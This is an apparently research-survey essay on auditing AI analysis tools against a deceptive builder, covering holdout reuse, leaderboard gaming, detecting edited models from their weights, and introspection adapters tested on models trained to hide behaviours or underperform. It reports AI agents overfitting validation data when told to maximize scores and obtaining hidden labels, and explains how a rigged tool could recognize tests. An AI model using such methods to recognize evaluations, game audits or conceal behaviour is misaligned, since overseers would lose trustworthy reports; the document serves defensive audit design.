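The calculation also assumes that the auditor runs the tool. If the builder runs it on its own computers and sends back reports, it can look at everything it receives before answering. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that manipulation is easier when the audited company knows every query before it has to answer any.

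*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make audits harder to manipulate when they test whether a prediction service treats two groups equally. The company must answer many more queries than the auditor needs. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, to fetch some of the answers without revealing which. In an ordinary audit of 400 queries, split evenly between the groups, a company can hide a one-percentage-point excess over the permitted gap by changing two answers. With the larger set, it must change many more.

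That helps because the auditor already knows the true answers to k of the queries. If the company changes m of n answers, and each known query has a probability q of going unrecognized, the auditor detects the manipulation with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

If 20 of 400 queries have known answers and the company can't tell which ones, it has a 10% chance of being caught if it changes 2 answers and an 88% chance if it changes 40. An auditor of analysis tools could similarly request reports on many models and check only some of the reports.

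Finally, the contest gives the builder one attempt. If the auditor drew four new families each time, the builder could resubmit the same tool and would have a 42% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same four families would prevent this, but would let the builder learn something about them from each result.

### What each released result costs

The sample-size formula requires a tool that doesn't depend on the secret edits. Once the builder receives results, its next tool may depend on those edits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple way to account for this by counting the different things the builder could have learned.

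Suppose the auditor has released k pass-or-fail results. There are 2ᵏ possible records of those results, and the builder has one next tool for each record. (If it makes random choices, imagine that it made them all in advance.) None of these 2ᵏ tools, taken individually, depends on the secret edits. A tool with a failure rate above p therefore passes all n edits with probability below e^(−pn), and the chance that any of the 2ᵏ tools does so is below 2ᵏe^(−pn). Setting this equal to d, the chance of error that the auditor will accept, gives the new limit:

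p = (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n.

With 300 edits and d = 0.05, the limit is 1% if the builder has received no results and 5.6% if it has received 20. For each result released, the auditor needs about 69 more edits to keep the limit at 1%, or about 14 more to keep it at 5%.

More detailed results cost much more. The next table applies the same count to 300 edits and 20 rounds of results.

| What the builder learns in each round | Tools that could reach the final verdict | Limit on the failure rate |
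|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.0% |
| Pass or fail, and testing ends at the first pass | 21 | 2.0% |
| Pass or fail | about a million | 5.6% |
| Score to the nearest 10% | about 10²¹ | 17% |
| Exact number of correct reports | about 10⁵⁰ | 39% |

In the second row, the auditor accepts the first tool that passes and then stops using those edits. The auditor loses much less than the general formula suggests, because a builder that is still submitting tools can only have received fails. Before its twenty-first attempt, for example, it has received twenty fails, which it could have predicted.

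Releasing results loosens the bound too much for held-out families, because there are so few of them. With six families, the exact formula, 1 − (d/2ᵏ)^(1/n), gives a bound of 39% when the auditor has released nothing, 46% after one result and 66% after five. The auditor should therefore release nothing about these families until the final decision.

All these limits describe the worst case, in which the builder turns every result into an advantage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) points out that reusing test data in practice, including in Kaggle's prediction contests, has caused much less overfitting than the theory allows. But Kaggle contestants were mostly trying to make good predictions, and an auditor can't assume the same of an untrusted builder.

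Measuring a tool's score takes more edits than showing that it rarely fails, because the number needed to estimate a score to within ε grows with 1/ε², while the number needed to bound a failure rate below p grows with 1/p. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) gives test-set sizes for a system that tests each new version of a model and tells its developers whether it passed. Testing 32 versions on one reused test set takes 6,279 examples, for an error of at most 5 percentage points and a 0.01% chance of being wrong. By the same formulas, it would take about 2,500 examples if the developers never received the results, and about 81,000 if every version had a fresh test set. Cutting the error to one point raises the size of the reused set to 156,955.

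### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that can answer many more questions about one secret set. It relies on the analyst having a training set of their own. For an audit, that would be a set of practice edits whose answers the builder knows. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The builder submits something to measure, such as the share of edits on which a new tool is correct.
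2. The auditor computes the score on the practice edits and on the secret edits, and compares the gap between them with a threshold that includes some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the auditor returns the practice score. The builder could have computed that score itself, so it learns only that the gap is small.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the auditor returns the secret score with fresh noise added, and subtracts one from a budget B.
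5. When the budget reaches zero, the auditor stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what a procedure releases. Because no single edit has much effect on the answers, the builder can't easily fit its tool to particular edits.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the builder has overfitted B times. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the secret set, because a builder whose practice scores are accurate uses up almost none of the B allowed overfits. The proof assumes that the secret examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the builder has no other access to them.

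They illustrated the danger with random data, on which no classifier can truly exceed 50% accuracy. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes. They used both sets to choose the 500 attributes that seemed most related to the label, and the resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. When they repeated the selection through Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared.

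The proof requires far more edits than any auditor could make. Suppose an auditor wants 20 answers, each within 10 percentage points, with a budget of 5 and a 5% chance of error. Under the theorem's constants, the auditor would need about 5.7 million secret edits. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked well with looser settings, but an auditor who used looser settings would have no proven guarantee against a hostile builder.

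Their other procedure, SparseValidate, suits a small audit better. It gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of alarms. If the auditor gives 20 answers and at most 2 are alarms, there are 211 possible records instead of a million. With 300 edits, this lowers the limit on the failure rate from 5.6% to 2.8%.

### The Ladder

Prediction contests usually publish each entrant's score on a hidden test set. Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how an entrant can exploit these scores without learning anything about the subject. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions on n examples, the published score exceeds the true score by an amount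 proportional to √(k/n).

Their remedy works like this:

1. The organizer keeps a record of the entrant's best score so far and chooses a step size, for example 1 percentage point.
2. The organizer scores each new submission on the hidden set.
3. If the new score beats the best by more than the step, the organizer publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step, and it becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise the organizer publishes the old best score again.

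A random submission rarely beats the best published score by a full step, so most submissions reveal no new score. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, up to a constant factor, however the entrant chooses its submissions. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below about (log(k)/n)^(1/2). In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, scores on the ordinary scoreboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

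The Ladder's error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so it works very well for contests with thousands of them. It is less useful to an auditor with 300 edits. For 20 submissions and a step of 10 points, the error bound is roughly 50 percentage points, compared with about 17 for releasing 20 plain pass-or-fail results.

Blum and Hardt's simplest version also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several copies of an AI builder may run and share what they learn, so the auditor should count the results released to all copies against one budget.

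### Spending the audit budget

An auditor with limited money has to choose between more families and more edits in each. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises that the number of groups usually matters more than their size. How far to take this depends on the cost of setting up a family. If that costs as much as making c edits, the most efficient number of edits per family is

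√(c(1 − r)/r).

Suppose a new family costs as much as 20 edits, the correlation is 0.5 and the auditor's budget equals the cost of 300 edits. The formula gives between 4 and 5 edits per family. Twelve families of 5 edits use the whole budget and are equivalent to 20 independent edits, while four families of 50 cost nearly as much and are equivalent to about 8.

However, five edits would often miss occasional failures in a family. The auditor needs 29 edits in a family to have a 95% chance of noticing a 10% failure rate. A reasonable compromise is to make a few edits in most families and many in the families closest to the changes that matter when the tool is used.

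Choosing between coarse and detailed results looks easier, because coarse results seem to do an honest builder little harm. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models on eight datasets and told them only whether each new model beat their best so far. These agents did at least as well on separate test data as agents that received full scores. With a limit of 50 submissions and 7 improvements, there are only about 14 million possible records by the seventh improvement, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) for unrestricted yes-or-no answers. But the agents' restraint depended on their access. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved results were more than 10% better on that data than on the separate test data.

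*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) tested a similar restriction over a longer search. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to 8 changes to a classifier, and the system used the same 2,000 examples each time to decide whether to adopt one. Adopting whichever change scored best led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs. The paper's method released only the decisions and required stronger evidence as the number of possible records grew. It adopted no false improvements, and its final classifiers gained 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for adopting the best scorer. A simpler correction that ignored the builder's learning also adopted no false improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that accounting for that learning was necessary to avoid them. But the simpler correction rejected so many real improvements that the classifiers gained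 only 2.35 points.

Neither experiment involved analysis tools, and a builder repairing a failed tool may need to know what went wrong. The auditor can give full details on practice edits without making the test on secret edits less statistically reliable. It can also reveal the secret edits that the tool failed on, as long as it never reuses them as secret edits.

The auditor also has to decide when to retire the rest. Suppose the auditor will test up to 20 versions of a tool and wants 95% confidence over the whole process that the failure rate is at most 5%. If testing ends at the first pass, 117 edits are enough for all 20 versions. If the auditor keeps using the set after some versions have passed, they need 329 edits to test a final tool that follows 20 results. Using a fresh set for every version could take 2,340 edits.

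Reusing edits takes far fewer of them than running fresh ones each round, as long as the builder learns nothing except the released results. If it obtains the edits themselves, as some AI research agents have done with hidden labels, the calculation no longer applies and the whole set is useless. With fresh edits, a leak spoils only one round. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this stricter method for AI systems that update themselves, and collects a fresh sample only after each candidate update is final.

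Renggli and colleagues' system raises an alarm when a test set has reached its planned number of uses. The developers can then practice on the old set while the testers prepare a new one. An auditor could do the same with ordinary edits, but reserve a few families of edits for a single test of the version of the tool that people will use.

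## Experiments: recognizing an edited model from its weights and activations

An auditor can sample hundreds of secret edits and still learn little if a tool can detect traces of editing in every edited model. Researchers have looked for such traces mainly to catch tampering or to check whether deliberately altered models are realistic enough to study.

A program that examines an edited model might identify what the edit changed, detect only that the model was edited, or infer that the model is a test. A before-and-after check requires a tool to identify the change, and detecting an edit does no harm by itself. A tool cheats only if it recognizes tests and reports on them differently, which it can do only if the auditor's edits differ from the changes that models undergo in ordinary use.

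### How ROME and MEMIT change a weight matrix

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, and one of its matrices, W, works roughly like a lookup table. It takes a vector k, the key, and returns another vector, Wk, the value. When the model reads the word *Finlandia*, the key identifies the subject and the value supplies information about it. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one such matrix in a middle layer so that, given the key for *Finlandia*, it returns a value that leads the model to answer Grieg.

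Let k* be that key and v* the new value. ROME needs an update ΔW for which (W + ΔW)k* = v*. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, give the formula:

ΔW = r k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where r = v* − Wk*.

The matrix C summarizes the keys that the model produces on ordinary text, and including it helps keep other facts intact. Multiplying ΔW by k* gives exactly r, the difference between the old value and the new one. For any other key k, the value changes by r times (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which is usually small if k comes from an unrelated subject.

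MEMIT, ROME's successor, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It puts the keys of N facts side by side in a matrix K and the differences in a matrix R:

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The pattern follows from these formulas. In ROME, r is a column vector and k*ᵀC⁻¹ is a row vector, so every row of ΔW is a multiple of k*ᵀC⁻¹. A MEMIT update for N facts has rank at most N, which is still small for a matrix with thousands of rows.

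Sometimes the pattern is visible without the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that ROME pushed more than 80% of the rows in the same direction in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The rows became so much more alike that an edited matrix stood out from the unedited ones. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved one way and half the opposite way, and this sign of an edit disappeared.

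The pattern left by a ROME edit also reveals a test if people will use the tool to examine versions that developers produce by further training. But if they will use it to screen downloaded models for tampering, ROME edits are realistic, because malicious editors commonly use the method, as Youssef and colleagues point out.

### Reading the new fact from the edited weights

Youssef and colleagues also trained a decoder to name the object that an edit had inserted, such as Grieg. The decoder received the edited model but not the original matrix or the question that the edit concerned.

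They swapped one edited matrix after another into the model and, each time, adjusted the other weights in one layer to make the model answer with the inserted object. The input text was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the model could get the answer only from the matrix. They trained on 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters, and tested on new edits from those relations and from 11 others. The table gives the accuracy for ROME.

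| Model | New edits, same relations | New edits, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

With r-ROME, an improved variant of ROME, the lowest accuracy on unseen relations was 85.5%. The decoder's task was to identify the content of an edit. Every matrix it received contained one, so the experiment did not test whether it could detect that a model had been edited.

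Decoding is much less accurate on some other kinds of edit. Decoders trained on MEMIT edits were right 91% of the time on Qwen2.5 but only 66% on Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit, a related method, confines its changes to directions unused by the knowledge it is meant to preserve. Decoders trained on AlphaEdit edits were right less than 3% of the time. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit makes the new object less prominent in the weights.

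Their test for telling edited weights from unedited ones uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. A ROME edit tends to dominate the largest pieces, so removing them changes an edited model more than an unedited one, even on unrelated text. The researchers had each model continue 100 Wikipedia passages with 0 to 15 of the largest pieces removed, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced 2.46 on average when edited and 1.37 when unedited, while Llama 3 produced 1.84 and 1.36. These differences are much smaller than the decoder's accuracy might suggest, and the averages don't show how often the test would misjudge a single model.

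Removing the largest pieces can also undo an edit, which is a bigger problem for an auditor. At the best settings, this restored the original answer for 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

Even if the auditor starts from a model that the builder has never had, a rigged tool could remove a few pieces from the edited model to make a rough copy of the original, then look for questions that the two versions answer differently. It would get some false alarms, because the removal changes other answers too. AlphaEdit makes this harder. The best results came from removing 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, which restored the original answer for only 81% and 64% of edits, respectively.

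### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. Training rewarded masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights and left the model's other behaviour alone. For ROME, they trained each mask on 3,000 edits from 10 relations and tested it on 1,700 new edits from the same relations.

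| Model | ROME: weights removed | ROME: new edits reversed | MEMIT: weights removed | MEMIT: new edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 4.5% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

"Reversed" means that the model again assigned a higher probability to the original answer than to the new one. If every edit depended on its own set of weights, a mask trained on some facts would have little effect on edits to other facts.

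The shared structure seems to be an exaggerated signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally does to a true one. Attention in later layers then depended so heavily on that signal that the original fact had little effect on the answer. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask on while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

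They showed that different edits have something in common, but they didn't build a detector, so they didn't show that a program can reliably tell an edited model from an unedited one. They suggest that the common structure may explain why other researchers could detect edits. They trained a separate mask for each method and model, so it is unclear whether ROME and MEMIT edits have enough in common for one detector to find both.

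The result does support the guess that a tool's results on edits from one family are strongly correlated.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact without erasing it. A tool that reads what the weights store might therefore list *Finlandia* under both Sibelius and Grieg. That report would be accurate, but an auditor whose answer key listed only Grieg would mark it wrong.

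### Reconstructing edits from the weight difference

A tool that has both the original and the edited weights can recover much more. Sun and colleagues use the fact that multiplying the ROME update by C cancels C⁻¹:

ΔW C = r k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Every row of the result is a multiple of k*, the key for the edited subject. That key hardly depends on the wording around the subject, so an attacker can compare it with the keys of other names. For a MEMIT update, the attack goes like this:

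1. Subtract the original weights from the edited ones. The rank of the difference gives the number of edited facts, N.
2. Multiply by C and find the N directions that the rows span.
3. Run the original model on a generic sentence about each candidate subject, and measure how much of the subject's key lies in those directions. The N highest scores identify the edited subjects.
4. For each subject, try a list of candidate prompts on both models. The edit makes the model unusually certain of its answer, so the prompt whose uncertainty drops most is probably the edited one.

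In batches of 10 to 100 facts, the attack found 93–100% of the subjects edited by MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The prompts were harder to identify. For MEMIT edits to simple statements, the attack's top-ranked prompt was correct 35–57% of the time, and the correct prompt was nearly always in the top 20. For edits phrased as questions, the top-ranked prompt was correct 4–40% of the time.

The attacker needs both sets of weights, knowledge of the editing method and its settings, and lists of candidate subjects and prompts that include the right ones. C is less of an obstacle, since an estimate from only 100 text samples worked well for MEMIT. A simpler attack that used only the two models' outputs found 45–88% of subjects in batches of 100 simple statements.

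This method recognizes an edit's content, and an honest comparison tool could do the same. A rigged tool with a stored copy of the original model could also use it, without querying the edited model thousands of times. AlphaEdit, which defeated the decoder from Youssef and colleagues, gave almost no protection against an attacker who had the original weights. Keeping the starting model secret is therefore especially important for such edits.

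Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that blends the keys of unrelated subjects into the update, so that the weight difference points to the wrong subjects. For MEMIT, the average rank of the true subjects fell from 51st, which is nearly perfect for a batch of 100, to 394th, and the edits worked as well as before. Stronger blending began to damage the edits. The defence hides which facts changed, but the edit can still be detected because the update is still low-rank.

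### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes far more weights than ROME does, and it has no formula to invert. But it can still leave a trace in the activations, even on text unrelated to the training examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from made-up documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or express a love of cats.

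The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer. They turned this average into a list of related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which made the output resemble the model's training data. For example, a model that had learned false rules about baking brought up recipes on unrelated prompts.

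They then gave the words and text samples to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the model had learned. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

The agent needed another model to compare with, but it didn't have to be the direct parent. In a test with five false facts and two models, the agent did about as well when the comparison model was a version from before chat training. So if an auditor fine-tunes a private model that descends from a public one, an agent may still be able to recognize the edit.

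*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a related method that needs no activations. It compares the two models' scores for each possible next token, then combines the differences over many texts into a ranked list of tokens.

Both methods reveal the content of a change, but the activation trace may also reveal that a test is under way. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models that had gone through broad chat training. The trace was also weaker in vision-language models that developers had adapted to a specialist field. A strong trace therefore suggests narrow fine-tuning, and if the tool normally examines broadly trained models, it also suggests a test.

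The likely cause is that all the training examples share a subject. A model can predict them slightly better by representing that subject whatever the text. When the researchers removed the trace, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, but predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them.

If that is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added web text. Adding only 4,000 pieces of web text made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the general subject. But some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false fact less well. Using fewer documents about the fact had the same drawback. An auditor who adds web text needs to check that the edit still worked.

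### Asking the model what it learned

A tool that can run the edited model may not need the original. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts by fine-tuning models on tens of thousands of made-up articles, textbook pages and other documents. They then told each model that someone had recently trained it on false information and asked what that information might be.

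One model had learned a false account in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous support from regulators. When asked to guess what false information it had learned, it named Relyvrio and a committee's recommendation. Some other models also named their implanted fact. They did so about as often when the researchers called the information true, so the subject was apparently just unusually likely to come up, and the models were not detecting a falsehood. A single question often failed, but the results improved when a second AI helped the model guess over four turns.

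Asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs also worked well. The made-up documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does, and the models had apparently learned to associate the fact with surprise. This is closer to recognizing a test, because the clue comes from how researchers wrote the documents rather than from the fact itself, and a naturally acquired belief usually wouldn't have that clue.

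Slocum and colleagues removed most of the problem with two precautions. They mixed the made-up documents with an equal number of web documents, and began every made-up document with a tag that they didn't train the model to produce. The model still learned the fact, but it learned to bring it up mainly after the tag. With both precautions, models could almost never name the fact when asked what they had been trained on, though they still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

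The choice of fact also matters. In another experiment, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained simple classifiers on its activations to separate true statements from false ones. They trained each classifier on all the subjects but one and tested it on the one left out. The classifiers caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Because the classifiers had to count the implanted true facts as true, they were detecting false content rather than edits. The result is still a reason to choose plausible edits over ones that contradict well-known facts.

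### Classifiers trained on the weights

If a builder can collect enough edited and unedited models, it can train a classifier to tell them apart without knowing what to look for. Huster, Lin and colleagues did this in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), using models from backdoor detection competitions, including the US government's TrojAI programme.

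Their method treats each weight as a separate piece of evidence. If all the models began as copies of one public model, it first subtracts that model's weights from each of them. It picks the matrices and then the 1,000 individual weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. It then fits a logistic regression, which gives each weight a fixed influence on the final score.

Models trained from random starting weights need an extra step because their neurons end up in arbitrary orders, so the 500th weight in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the numbers in each matrix from smallest to largest. The table gives the chance that a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

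| Task and type of network | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, ResNet | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Public model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
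| Street scenes, vision transformer | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helps when the order of the neurons is arbitrary, but otherwise it discards useful information. It would also undo an auditor's shuffling of the neurons.

The method generally needs about 50 training models that resemble the ones it will judge. Its score fell to 0.52 in one TrojAI round, when the test models came from a different distribution and used different backdoor triggers. In a smaller experiment with sorted weights, a classifier trained on one kind of trigger scored 0.83 to 1.0 on another. So an unfamiliar edit might escape detection, but an auditor can't count on it. A builder can also make its own training models if it guesses how the auditor makes edits. Huster and colleagues suspect that backdoors are harder to find in models with a lot of spare capacity, which would help an auditor who edits large language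 models.

Adapters can be even easier to classify. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarized each low-rank adapter in 20 numbers describing its updates to the attention matrices. A logistic regression then separated clean from backdoored adapters with 100% accuracy in three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using simple measures of update size in one small Qwen model. In one competition, however, Huster and colleagues found that a classifier using only the sizes of whole matrices was right just 64% of the time.

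Both adapter methods read the update, BA, from a separate file. An auditor can remove this advantage by adding BA to the original weights and handing over only the sum. A tool with a copy of the original weights could still recover BA by subtracting them from the sum.

These classifiers recognize a kind of edit rather than tests in general, because the clean models in the competitions were test models too. A researcher could measure recognition of tests by training the same classifiers to separate models that an auditor had edited from models that developers had changed in ordinary work. If the classifiers separated those perfectly, the recognition bound would place no limit on a tool's failures in use. Minder and colleagues' comparison with chat training comes closest to this experiment, and it suggests that models fine-tuned on a single subject, with no other data mixed in, would be easy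 to pick out.

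## Experiments: tools faced with kinds of edit they were not built on

Several research groups have trained analysis tools on edits with known answers and then tested them on other kinds of edit. The builders were people with no reason to cheat, so their results show how badly a tool can overfit even when its builder is honest.

### Training a model to describe its own edit

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built a tool called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It is a low-rank adapter that someone adds to an edited model, which then answers a question about how it differs from the original. They trained it like this:

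1. Pick a topic, such as basketball, and a secret three-digit code. Fine-tune a copy of a public model to bring up the topic only when the user's message starts with that code.
2. Repeat this for 4,760 topics, each with its own small weight change, and set 100 of them aside.
3. Add one shared adapter to each of the other 4,660 edited models in turn and ask, "What topic were you trained on?" Adjust only the shared adapter, so that the right topic becomes a more likely answer.
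4. Add the finished adapter to the 100 models set aside and ask the same question.

A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, a small public model, the adapter averaged 4.76 on the new topics, while the edited models averaged 1.21 without it.

New triggers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character, the average was 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. The adapter had trained only on rank-one changes but also worked well on changes of higher rank. On full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the adapter for Gemma3-4B still did well, while the one for Qwen3-4B did much worse, though still better than using no adapter.

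Goel and colleagues then trained a second adapter on a different task. Each edited model in this task had learned 100 invented news stories that shared a headline, and the adapter had to recover that headline. They also tested each adapter on the other's task.

| Adapter | Qwen3-4B, hidden topics | Qwen3-4B, news | Gemma3-4B, hidden topics | Gemma3-4B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
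| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless on the other task, although both sets of edits came from fine-tuning low-rank adapters on text written by a language model. An auditor who defined edit families only by how the edits were made might well have put both sets in the same family.

The test doesn't show exactly what went wrong. The researchers asked each adapter the question it had trained on, and another model converted the answer into the other task's format. So an adapter may have failed to read the edit, or it may have learned to give only one type of answer.

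Adapters also failed on part of the familiar task. When Goel and colleagues trained them to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 codes right in any of the five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be harder than finding the behaviour.

### Introspection adapters

Goel and colleagues blamed the failure between tasks on training data that was too small and too uniform. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried larger models and much more varied edits. They made 682 edited models in eight categories, which included backdoors, odd habits, harmful role-play and deliberately poor performance on some subjects. Their method has four steps:

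1. Write a one-sentence description of each behaviour in the first person, for example, "I downplay fire risks to cause harm."
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model to show each behaviour. For most categories, the training examples come from instructing the base model to behave that way and keeping the answers that comply.
3. Train one shared adapter across all the copies. Ask each copy general questions about its unusual habits, and adjust the adapter so that the correct description becomes more likely.
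4. Collect the adapter's reports on behaviours kept out of step 3, have another model score their accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones. This uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

To find out how much variety helps, they trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories. On new behaviours of familiar kinds, the share of reports that named the behaviour rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven.

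They also used models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. On these models, the share rose only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

The 20.5% is surprisingly low, given that a five-category adapter for the same model reached 77.3% in another experiment on new behaviours of the kinds it had trained on. The diversity test probably covered all the categories, so an adapter trained on only one faced mostly unfamiliar kinds. If so, much of the rise to 64.4% came from adding those kinds to the training data, and the AuditBench figures are a better guide to how a tool would perform on a family of edits that its builder has never had.

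Shenoy and colleagues scored higher with a larger model. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and gave it to an AI investigator that could also chat with the AuditBench models. The investigator made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time. This isn't comparable with the 10%, which counts single reports from a smaller model. The next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison reached 53%, although Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, which doesn't look inside the model.

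More training data didn't always help. Training on only 40% of the behaviours in each category made no difference on AuditBench and little on familiar kinds. Adding a category of harmless role-play lowered the share of correct reports on one group of AuditBench behaviours from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter learned to expect harmless behaviour.

Reports on unfamiliar models were often incomplete. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts, but none of the reports mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automated grader. The adapter's reports included 16 of these habits but never the goal that connected them.

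### Reports of behaviours that are not there

Shenoy and colleagues warn that their adapter often reports behaviours from its training set in models that don't have them. This was especially common on the unedited base model.

Even a partly correct report can contain such errors. The UK's AI Security Institute trained two models to hide some of their abilities. Deliberate underperformance appeared in 33.0% of the adapter's reports on them, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without that behaviour. But in most of these reports the details, such as a password that restores good answers, came from the adapter's own training set. The researchers had no harmless model of that size as a control, and they accept that the adapter may have reacted to some other feature the models shared with its training set.

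A before-and-after check misses this fault if the tool reports the same false habit both times, so the auditor also has to read the report on the original model.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the published introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B on eight fine-tuned models. They asked 100 questions about each model, took five answers to each question, and counted a question as a hit if any answer described the behaviour. The hit rate was 100% for a model that slipped French phrases into its English and 0% for one that switched entirely to French after a trigger. For the second model, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other odd behaviour.

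They then changed only the fine-tuning settings for the first behaviour. The adapter had scored 100% on edits of rank 16. On edits of rank 64, which also had a different scaling factor and left out the last ten layers, it scored 10%. When the edits included those layers, it scored 4%, so the drop came from the rank, the scaling factor or both.

This result is more striking because the adapter had probably trained on that behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the likely split between training and test data, and the French-phrases dataset fell in the training part, though they couldn't confirm the split. So the adapter may have failed on a behaviour it had trained on because someone had installed it with different settings. The effect wasn't consistent. Across three other behaviours, the same change of settings lowered the hit rate for one, left it about the same for another and raised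 it from 0% to 33% for the third.

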